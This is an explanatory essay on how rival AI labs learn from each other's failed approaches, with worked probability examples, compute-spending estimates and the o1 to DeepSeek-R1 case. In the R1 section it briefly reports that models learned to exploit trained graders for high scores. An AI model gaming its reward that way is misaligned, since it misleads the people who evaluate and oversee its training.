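# How knowledge of failed approaches spreads between AI labs

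## What is a known dead end, and why would a rival want to hear of one?

AI companies learn to build better models largely by trying things, many of which fail. A dead end is an approach that a lab has tried, judged fruitless and dropped. Competitors are often considering the same approach, and one that hears of the failure can skip it. The chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt was the only Frenchman to work on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Bertrand Goldschmidt*. He later said that, for anyone starting research across a wide technical field, nothing is more important than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success". He was talking about the Smyth Report, the American government's public account of the project, and he thought such knowledge useful even where it covered only basic principles.

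A dead end is an approach that a lab has decided not to pursue further because of one or more negative results, meaning tests in which the approach did not work or gave no gain. The decision may be wrong, since an idea that fails in one lab can succeed in another. A rival that hears of a dead end therefore learns that another lab gave up on the idea, not that the idea cannot work.

### Four things a rival can learn

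Goldschmidt's phrase "can or cannot" covers two different pieces of knowledge, and a newcomer who has both may still not know how to do the work. To illustrate the differences, suppose that Alder, an invented frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the best current level), wants a model that keeps learning after its release, so that it still remembers on Friday what it learned from Monday's work. Alder's competitor is Birch.

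Alder's researchers first try the obvious method, which is to adjust all of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, every night using the day's work. The model learns the new lessons but loses old ones. Next they leave the original parameters alone and add a small block of new ones for each week's lessons. This works for about a month, and then the blocks begin to interfere with one another. Finally, they mix each day's new material with a large amount of old training text, in a proportion that depends on how unfamiliar the new material is to the model. That works, and Alder launches a product.

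The launch alone gives Birch an existence proof. It shows that somebody has reached the goal, but not how. Birch has heard nothing about blocks or mixtures, but it now has a reason to keep going when its own attempts fail. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) quotes a physicist as saying of the helium-neon laser, "Once you know it will go you can do it." Lining the laser up took so much patience that nobody who doubted it could work would have persisted.

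Now suppose Birch hears at a conference dinner that Alder gave up on the weekly blocks. How Birch should interpret this dead end depends on whether it also has the existence proof. If Alder has launched nothing, the failure is a small reason to doubt that anyone can reach the goal. If the product is already on sale, some method must work, so ruling out the blocks makes each of Birch's remaining ideas a little more promising, unless the answer is one Birch has not thought of.

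The recipe is a description of the method that worked, detailed enough for others to repeat it. Here, it includes the rule for the mixture, the settings and preferably the code. Once Birch has the recipe, it has little need of Alder's dead ends for this goal. They become useful again when Birch tries to improve the recipe, because the natural variations include the ones its inventors tried and dropped.

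Birch may follow the recipe exactly and still get a model that forgets. An engineer at Alder would have looked at the first hour's measurements, seen that the old text was too uniform, and started again. She has never written down what she looks for and might find it hard to explain. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge.

### How a frontier lab does its research

How much Birch gains by crossing off an idea depends on what it costs to try one. Labs usually test a new idea first on a small model, which needs few chips, and compare the result with the same model without the change. They then test the ideas that show a gain on progressively larger models. These larger tests are necessary because a gain at small size can shrink or vanish at large size, while some changes help mainly at large size. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one such change,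 and its advantage grows with the amount of computation. Before the final training run, the large computation that produces the released model, the lab runs further experiments to prepare for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing power, says people often call these "derisking runs".

The scarce input is computing power, or "compute", which means time on specialised chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Even with budgets that large, a chip running one experiment cannot run another or serve customers at the same time. Smaller companies are more constrained. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) did together.

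Less than half of research compute goes into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at three companies. At OpenAI, final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion spent on research compute in 2024. They took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, each over a period of about a year. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents the companies filed when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of these two companies' final runs from the number of calculations each model needed, the likely efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them.

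These figures are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The figures also measure money, and experiments waste more chip time than a final run does, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The remaining 80 or 90% includes basic research, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and successful experiments, so it doesn't measure failure.

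Still, outside knowledge could reduce the exploratory part of the budget. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what works at the frontier could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A competitor that learns only what failed saves less, because it still has to find an approach that works.

### Which failures are worth hearing about

A report that an idea failed can mean several things. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) proposes putting failed research on record and sorts failures by the quality of the test behind them. In a methodological failure, the test was flawed, for example because the researchers used the wrong statistics or too small a sample. A substantive null result comes from a sound test that found no effect. A failure is ambiguous when nobody can tell whether the idea or its execution was to blame.

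The failure of Alder's weekly blocks could fit any of these categories. If a bug in the code made the blocks interfere, the test was flawed. If the researchers tried many block sizes and settings and the interference came back every time, the failure is a sound null result. If they ran the experiment once, on a small model in a busy week, and moved on, the failure is ambiguous.

A null result from a sound test is the most useful kind of failure for a rival to hear about. Lee judges such results almost always informative, and methodological failures informative only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would save others from repeating it. Lee is writing about science in general, but competing labs have a further reason to prefer sound null results. A rival that mistakes a flawed test for a sound one may abandon an idea that works, and would have been better off hearing nothing.

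Lee offers the sorting as preliminary and has not tested it, but by its standard a good share of the dead ends inside AI labs are probably ambiguous. One of Lee's examples of a weak failure is a preliminary computational experiment that never settled on a stable result. Such a failure may come from a choice in the implementation and be little evidence against the idea. Quick tests on small models produce many failures of this sort. A lab in a hurry also has little reason to find out why an idea failed, since it only has to decide whether to spend more compute on it. By the time a competitor hears that "they tried that and it didn't work", the details needed to sort the failure have usually been lost.

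### Why so much of this knowledge stays in people's heads

Birch would like a list of everything Alder has tried and dropped, with reasons, but often no such list exists, even inside Alder. According to Lee, experienced researchers develop a sense of which directions look promising from their failed attempts, and they pass it on through mentoring and conversation.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, or while believing a wrong explanation. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi argues that such a skill can be taught only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to work out what the instructions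 leave out. An engineer who can tell from early measurements that a training run is going wrong has a skill similar to the doctor's.

Collins uses the term more broadly. For him, tacit knowledge is whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulae, diagrams or words. He distinguishes five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: tricks of the trade that people prefer to keep, or that a journal has no room to print.
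- Mismatched salience: one side does not think to mention a detail and the other does not think to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: things that a person can show but not describe.
- Unrecognised knowledge: habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do.
- Uncognizable knowledge: abilities, such as forming a proper sentence in one's own language, that people exercise without knowing how.

Much knowledge of failure is tacit only in the weaker sense that nobody has written it down. Alder could easily say "The blocks interfere after a month" but doesn't, either to keep it secret or because nobody asks. Dead ends are therefore easier to pass on than skills, and a single conversation can be enough.

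Collins's study of a new type of gas laser shows how failures go missing from the written record. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone. A *Physics Today* Q&A with Collins (2021) gives one reason. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, a dead end that no article had warned them about. This made the wire to the laser's top electrode too long, so the current could not change fast enough for the laser to work. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they copied it.

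The other case is a measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal comes to rest. A Moscow group had reported figures of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while no laboratory elsewhere got beyond about 50 million. Physicists in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after a Moscow colleague had twice come to work with them. They learned from him to hang the crystal from fine silk thread instead of the steel piano wire they had been using. The Russians had already found by trial that other silks did worse. The Glasgow physicists also learned that their long suspensions wasted attempts, and that they did not need to pump the air out for two and a half hours before every trial run. By their own account, the most important thing they learned was patience.

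Collins's cases concern physical apparatus, whereas AI researchers work mostly in software, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. A lab that shares its code therefore passes on much that a laser builder could not. But the final code may contain no trace of the versions the lab rejected.

This is close to a point that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made about expertise. The expert systems of his day, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, held almost nothing but positive rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) argued that much of what experts know is what to avoid. A person leaving a room, for example, never even thinks of using the window. Minsky thought good problem-solvers stand out by how few attempts they need, because they have learned not to consider the useless ones. Others overlook this knowledge because,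 as he put it, "knowledge about what not to do never appears in behavior". Birch can therefore study Alder's product for months and see only the choices that Alder made. Minsky argued from reflection, without measurements, and conceded that the importance of negative knowledge is hard to assess by experiment.

### How the knowledge travels

These kinds of knowledge spread between labs through four main channels. Announcements, such as product launches and demonstrations, show rivals that something can be done but usually reveal little about the method. Publications can describe a method in full, though researchers in most fields report their successes far more often than their failures. Conversation among researchers, which Epoch AI calls gossip, suits dead ends well because it takes only a few seconds to say "we tried that". Hiring brings over the person who did the work, along with their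 tacit skill and whatever they remember of what failed.

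## How much research can a rival save by knowing what failed?

How much a list of failed approaches helps a rival depends largely on whether the rival already knows the goal can be reached. A small calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose the invented labs Alder and Birch both want to build a model that keeps learning after its release, and there are ten possible routes. There is a 50% chance that exactly one route works, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 50% chance that none does. Testing a route costs 1 unit, which could stand for a million dollars, and always shows correctly whether the route works. Birch tests one route at a time and stops when it finds one that works. How large must the prize be for the search to be worth starting?

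If one route works, Birch is equally likely to find it on any of the ten tests, so it needs 5.5 tests on average. If none works, it pays for all ten. The expected cost is half of 5.5 plus half of 10, or 7.75 tests. Birch wins the prize only half the time, so the prize must be worth at least 7.75 divided by ½, or 15.5 tests, for the search to be worth starting. If it is, Birch should keep going after each failure, because the chance that the next route works rises from 1 in 20 at the start to 1 in 11 for the last route.

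Now suppose Birch learns that Alder tested five of the ten routes and that all five failed. There were twenty equally likely cases at the start. In ten of them a different route works, and in the other ten none does. Alder's failures rule out five of the cases in which a route works. Only five of the remaining fifteen end in success, so Birch's chance of reaching the goal has dropped from a half to a third. Birch would need three tests on average if one of the remaining routes works and five if none does, or 4.33 tests on average overall. Dividing 4.33 by a third gives a required prize worth 13 tests.

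Knowing that some approach works is far more useful than knowing which ones failed. If Birch knows only that something works, it expects to pay 5.5 for tests and is sure to win, so a prize of 5.5 is enough to cover the cost on average. If it also knows the five failed approaches, it needs three tests on average, and with the recipe it needs one.

| What Birch knows | Chance of success | Average number of tests | Smallest worthwhile prize |
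|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 7.75 | 15.5 |
| Five dead ends | 1/3 | 4.33 | 13 |
| That something works | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Knowing about five dead ends lets Birch skip half of the tests, but it lowers the required prize by only a sixth, because the failures also make it less likely that any route works. The chance that each remaining route works rises from 5% to just 6.7%. Once Alder has launched a product, the same knowledge raises that chance from 10% to 20% and cuts the required prize by 45%. With a prize of 20, knowing about the dead ends raises Birch's expected profit from 2.25 to 2.33 before the launch and from 14.5 to 17 after it.

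With a prize of 4, Birch should start searching if it knows about both the existence proof and the dead ends, but not if it knows about only one of them.

A list of dead ends alone can save a lot of work for a rival that was going to search anyway, even when the list does little to persuade a doubtful rival to start. If Alder's five routes really are dead and Birch is determined to try everything, Birch will run an average of 8.5 tests without the list and 4.3 with it.

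The calculation assumes that at most one route works, so each failure makes the others a little more likely to work. If the routes are instead independent, one failure doesn't change the odds for the rest. For an even chance that at least one of the ten works, each needs a chance of about 6.7%. Birch should then test a route whenever the prize is above 14.9, however many others have failed. Knowing about five dead ends saves it five tests but doesn't change the required prize, and its chance of reaching the goal falls from 50% to 29%. With an existence proof, at least one of the ten must work, so each failure again makes the remaining routes more likely to work. The required prize is then about 4.9, or 2.9 if Birch also knows about the five dead ends.

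Different approaches can also fail for the same reason. If Alder's weekly blocks failed because any added block disturbs the old ones, the failure is evidence against every design that adds blocks, and hearing about it should make Birch less willing to test those designs.

### Why rivals keep quiet, and what it costs

So far Birch has simply heard about Alder's failures, but Alder has a reason not to mention them. Akcigit and Liu (2016) model this problem in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. Two firms, one faster than the other, can each work on a risky line of research or a safe one. The risky line may yield a large prize or turn out to be a dead end, while the safe line is certain to yield a smaller prize. Results arrive at random times, the first firm to succeed on a line takes its whole prize, and a firm that leaves a line cannot return to it. Each firm can see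 its rival's successes, for example through patents, but not the rival's dead ends or which line it is working on.

If the firms shared everything they learned, the best plan would be for both to work on the risky line until one got a result, good or bad, and then for both to switch to the safe line. When the firms compete, one that hits a dead end moves to the safe line without telling its rival. If the rival knew, it would move too, and the two would have to race for a prize that the first firm could have pursued alone for a while.

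A firm stays silent about a dead end if the safe line is worth anything at all after costs, because revealing the dead end loses it a little and gains it nothing. It loses nothing by revealing the dead end only if the safe line is worth nothing after costs. However much work its rival wastes, the firm's decision does not change, because it does not bear the cost of that waste.

Silence about dead ends causes two losses. In what Akcigit and Liu call the dead-end inefficiency, a firm keeps working on a risky line of research after its rival has found that it leads nowhere. In the early-switching inefficiency, a firm gives up on a risky line that may be good, because the longer its rival goes without announcing anything, the more likely it is that the rival hit a dead end and quietly left, though it may simply have found nothing yet.

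In the model, if the risky line starts with a chance *m* of being good and the rival gets results at rate *s*, then after a time *t* with no news the chance has fallen to *m* / (1 + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *t*). The chance falls more quickly when the rival is fast, because a fast rival should have found something by then. The slower firm therefore leaves the risky line early, while the faster one stays until it has a result. If the rival succeeds on the safe line while the slower firm is still on the risky one, the slower firm can infer that the rival hit a dead end on the risky line.

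Akcigit and Liu (2013) worked through a drug-development example in the working-paper version, with values based on a report by the American drug industry's trade association. The risky line has about a one-in-six chance of being good. A good result is worth $1.4 billion, compared with $87 million for the safe line. After 36 months without news, the slower firm has lowered its estimate of the chance that the risky line is good to about 6%, and it abandons the line.

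In this example, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on risky research for every successful risky drug, compared with 11 years if they share what they find. The cost per drug is $499 million without sharing and $382 million with it. When one firm repeats the other's dead end, the repetition lasts 9.6 months on average for the slower firm and 11.4 months for the faster one.

Akcigit and Liu then reduced the safe prize to $1 after costs. The firms still hid their failures, and the loss was $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have produced by cooperating. Nearly all of the loss came from repeated dead ends. Early switching accounted for about $24,000, though Akcigit and Liu note that it also delays the risky drug, a delay that would matter more if they counted the benefit to patients.

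AI labs easily meet the model's condition for staying silent about dead ends, since a frontier lab that drops one idea has others to turn to, and at least one of them is presumably worth something. The model fits AI less well in other ways. Several companies sell similar AI products at the same time, so the lab that comes second still earns money. Rivals also learn things through talk and hiring, which the model rules out. I would not apply the 12% figure to AI, but the reason for silence still applies. That reason also led Akcigit and Liu to design a scheme that pays firms for reporting dead ends.

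Firms may hide successes too. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled a two-stage race whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves it early announces the solution and collects the reward. A firm that solves it later, when its rival is close to giving up, keeps quiet in the hope that the rival will quit. The rival then doesn't learn that the stage can be solved. In the ten-route example, such an existence proof lowers Birch's required prize by 10, while five dead ends lower it by 2.5, so hiding a success may do more damage than hiding failures.

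### How much of a lab's spending could a rival skip?

The best clue to how much a rival could save in AI is how labs split research compute between final training runs and everything else. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to final training runs and roughly $4.5 billion to everything else.

That estimate is based on limited data. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last three months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion for 2024. It added the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

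The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. That gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

The gap at OpenAI probably widened the following year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected research spending rose to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

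Anthropic has given a similar hint. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that it trained most of its frontier models with no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A reply points out that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million.

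*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably goes to serving customers, so the two numbers do not give a ratio for research spending. But they suggest that a single final training run is now a small part of a frontier lab's budget.

If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this prediction on MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimate that MiniMax's share is more than double OpenAI's, which fits Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its estimated share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence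 inconclusive because it comes from only three companies and each estimate has a wide margin of error.

The best-known cost figure for a cheap model leaves out the experiments. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure therefore doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent on dead ends or how much it saved by learning from others.

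All these figures are only upper bounds on the compute a rival could save by knowing what failed, and probably loose ones. The spending outside final runs includes work that succeeded, and a rival with a complete list of OpenAI's failures would still have to do its own version of much of that work. In the ten-route example, Birch still needs three tests on average, instead of 5.5, when it knows that one route works and which five fail.

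A rival saves nothing by learning that an idea failed if it would never have tried that idea. It may want to repeat other failed experiments, since its models and data differ from the leader's and reports of failure can be wrong. But besides compute, the rival also saves months of its researchers' time, which may matter more in a close race.

Labs seem to think that rivals could save a good deal. The research group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This description does not distinguish failed approaches from successful ones, so it shows that Anthropic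 considers its research results valuable to competitors, but not how much of that value comes from knowing what didn't work.

### Does cheaper search make a rival's failures less valuable?

AI models now choose experiments, and the best do it with less compute than human experts. If labs come to need less compute to find dead ends, knowing about a rival's failures should save them less.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same one in every test, writes the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human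 experts, at least two for each task, to work with the same coding model and the same time limit on the chip, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The score is the compute the expert needs to reach a certain result divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

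Suppose Birch's search became 2.3 times as efficient and this cut the cost of every test by the same factor. In the ten-route example, knowing the five dead ends would then lower the required prize by 1.1 instead of 2.5. Knowing what failed is also less useful to a lab that can predict failures without running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If a lab can predict most failures, it gains from hearing about a rival's failures only when they are surprising.

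The value of knowing what failed may not fall as fast as the TasteVal scores rise. The tasks are much smaller than the experiments that cost frontier labs the most. Each runs on one chip and gives quick, clear feedback, whereas a lab may need thousands of chips to discover that a promising idea stops working at large scale. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

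The savings in money also came mostly from wages. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, but the full 40 hours of chip time cost only $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn charged. Chips are the scarce input for a frontier lab, so a thirty-fold saving on researchers' pay would not make its large experiments thirty times cheaper.

The models were better at refining known ideas than at finding new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An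 AI researcher that works this way will rule out approaches quickly, but some of them would have worked.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, about which even experts often disagree. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with those judgements about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reports of dead ends may be especially useful for choosing problems, since they can steer a lab away from a whole line of work before it runs any experiments.

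Knowing what failed could even become more valuable as ideas become easier to produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. One formula he uses makes software progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI quadruples a lab's research labour while its chips stay the same, each extra chip-hour becomes about 2.1 times as valuable. Learning about a rival's failed approach, if it saves the lab a day of experiments, is then worth about twice as much as before.

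Better choice of experiments and a greater supply of ideas therefore have opposite effects on the value of knowing what failed. I expect knowledge of small, predictable failures to lose most of its value, since a lab can soon rediscover them for a few hundred dollars. Knowledge of failures that appear only at large scale should stay valuable for longer, because a rival still has to use a lot of compute to find them.

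## What does an announcement that something works tell rivals?

When Alder puts its product on sale, Birch learns that someone has reached the goal, and in the ten-route example this helped Birch more than a list of five dead ends. After a real launch, rivals can also use the product to find out what it does well and badly. The price gives a rough ceiling on what the model costs to run, unless the company is selling at a loss. The model's speed is a clue to its size, since a small model usually answers faster than a large one on the same chips. Epoch AI judged from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from.

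Rivals can also infer from the launch date that the method existed by then, though the company may have had it for months. Companies usually publish something about how the product works, and rivals read it closely for hints.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning model", a type of language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave detailed results. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

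OpenAI gave much less detail about the method. It said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good outcomes, and called the training "highly data-efficient". Two graphs showed accuracy rising with the amount of this training and with the time the model spent thinking. OpenAI published several examples of the model's reasoning, but it did not explain what was rewarded, which problems it had used or how much compute the training took. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

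These hints narrowed the search. Rivals could infer from the mention of reinforcement learning that clever prompts and human-written solutions were probably not enough. The graphs may have been more useful, because they gave any lab that had dropped a similar idea after seeing a small gain in a small test a reason to try again with more compute.

### Four months from o1 to R1

Other clues pointed towards methods that turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when the model wrote 1,000 answers to each problem and a "learned scoring function" ranked them. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2023, reported better results from a grader trained to judge each step of a solution than from one trained to judge only the final answer. An outsider could reasonably guess that o1 depended on step-by-step grading, or on tree search, in which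 a program explores many possible next steps and abandons the weak ones.

Several groups used tree search or trained models to score individual reasoning steps. Alibaba's Marco-o1, from November 2024, used tree search, and Microsoft's rStar-Math, from January 2025, used both methods. We can't easily tell how many groups tried these methods in total, because those that failed had little reason to publish.

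DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. DeepSeek gave each answer one reward for a correct final result and another for following the required layout, but did not grade the reasoning in between.

The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each of the 16 answers by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the reward for layout. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

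DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way alone, and its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added further stages to produce R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek chose not to use trained graders for reasoning problems because it had seen models learn to get high scores by exploiting them. It had also tried step-by-step grading and tree search, and listed both among its failures.

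DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had published for o1.

DeepSeek needed less than 130 days to get a reasoning model working. It opened a preview of R1 to the public on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. Before releasing V3 in late December, it used an in-house reasoning model to write some of V3's training material, according to *DeekSeek v3 the six million dollar model*. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, much of the delay between o1 and competing releases was spent turning a working method into a product.

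### How quickly others reproduced R1

DeepSeek published R1's method and parameters and let users read its reasoning in full, but withheld the training data and many of the settings. The first small reproductions took days. Within about a week, a Berkeley project called TinyZero had used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a small model on a number puzzle for about $30.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the larger efforts, which took longer. Many groups tried to match the smaller models DeepSeek had made by training existing open-weight models on R1's output. DeepSeek's best 32-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 72.6% on the AIME. Two outside groups, AM and Light-R1, reached 72.7% and 73.0% with models of the same size. Both trained on reasoning generated by R1, AM on 1.4 million examples and Light-R1 on fewer than 80,000. A third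 project, LIMO, scored 57.1% using only 817 carefully chosen examples.

DeepSeek's 130 days without the recipe can't be compared directly with the 100 days or less that later groups took with it, because the jobs were different. DeepSeek had to find a method and then build a model as good as o1. The groups that followed R1 had the method and were mostly building smaller models. They had little reason to rebuild R1, because anyone could download it. The week that TinyZero needed is a better guide to how much time a published recipe saves in getting the basic method to work. The groups spent most of the remaining time on the data and settings that DeepSeek had left out of the recipe.

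R1 also showed its reasoning, so a rival could ask it thousands of questions and train on what it wrote. Rivals could not train on o1's raw reasoning because OpenAI had hidden it.

### Altman on copying

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works," and that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky when you don't know whether it will work. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) described the post as an apparent dig at DeepSeek and other competitors.

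Altman was describing the value of an existence proof, which he had an obvious interest in stressing. One reply is that leaders also build on other people's work. ChatGPT is based on the Transformer, which came from a paper by Google researchers, as *How Google gave the key breakthrough technology for ChatGPT to OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023) points out. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of "think step by step" prompting, which researchers introduced in a May 2022 paper.

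The reply doesn't refute Altman, because OpenAI still took a risk: Google's paper gave it a recipe for one component, but nobody had yet shown that a product like ChatGPT would work. The reply does make "copy" a less convincing description of what DeepSeek did. DeepSeek knew that o1 worked and had a few hints about how, but it had to find a working method itself, and at least two of the methods it tried failed.

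### Would rivals have got there anyway?

The 130 days between the launches of o1 and R1 are not enough evidence that o1's launch caused R1. Epoch AI calls this kind of influence a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab makes a breakthrough and the others realise that it is possible and put more effort into it.

However, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1. Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning without tree search or step-by-step grading. It could not have copied R1 in that time, so the two labs had arrived at similar methods separately. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and argued in 1961 that they are the normal pattern in science, because researchers in the same period work on the same problems with the same knowledge.

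DeepSeek and Moonshot could read the same papers. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics when it published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI launched o1-preview. The launch may have persuaded DeepSeek to spend more on this work, or it may have changed little.

Both labs had also seen o1, so Kimi k1.5 is compatible with either explanation. A reasoning model built by a lab that had not heard of o1 would show which explanation is right, but no such lab existed after September 2024.

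Followers can also catch up quickly simply because computing power grows and methods improve. A result that strains the leader's budget one year is affordable the next. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

Followers can also train on the leader's output. In January 2025, OpenAI and President Trump's top AI adviser suggested that DeepSeek had done this with ChatGPT. Neither had disclosed specific evidence of intellectual property theft at the time, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). Such training could have improved V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, but it explains R1's reasoning less well because OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across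 many kinds of task typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well.

The existence proof had a clearer influence in biology. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, became well known in late 2020. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team knew only the outline of its design, not the details of the network or the training. Within seven months the team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper, so the team had built it without the paper. Working from the existence proof and the outline, the team reached an average of 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

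Publishing a method does not guarantee quick imitation. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (Ben Cottier, 2022) traces the spread of models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design and training in far more detail than the company later gave for o1. Even so, the Korean company Naver took a year to announce a Korean-language model of similar size, and Meta took two years to release OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3. This was probably because few organisations in 2020 had the chips for such a large training run or wanted to spend that much on one, whereas in 2024 a lab could add reasoning to a model it already had.

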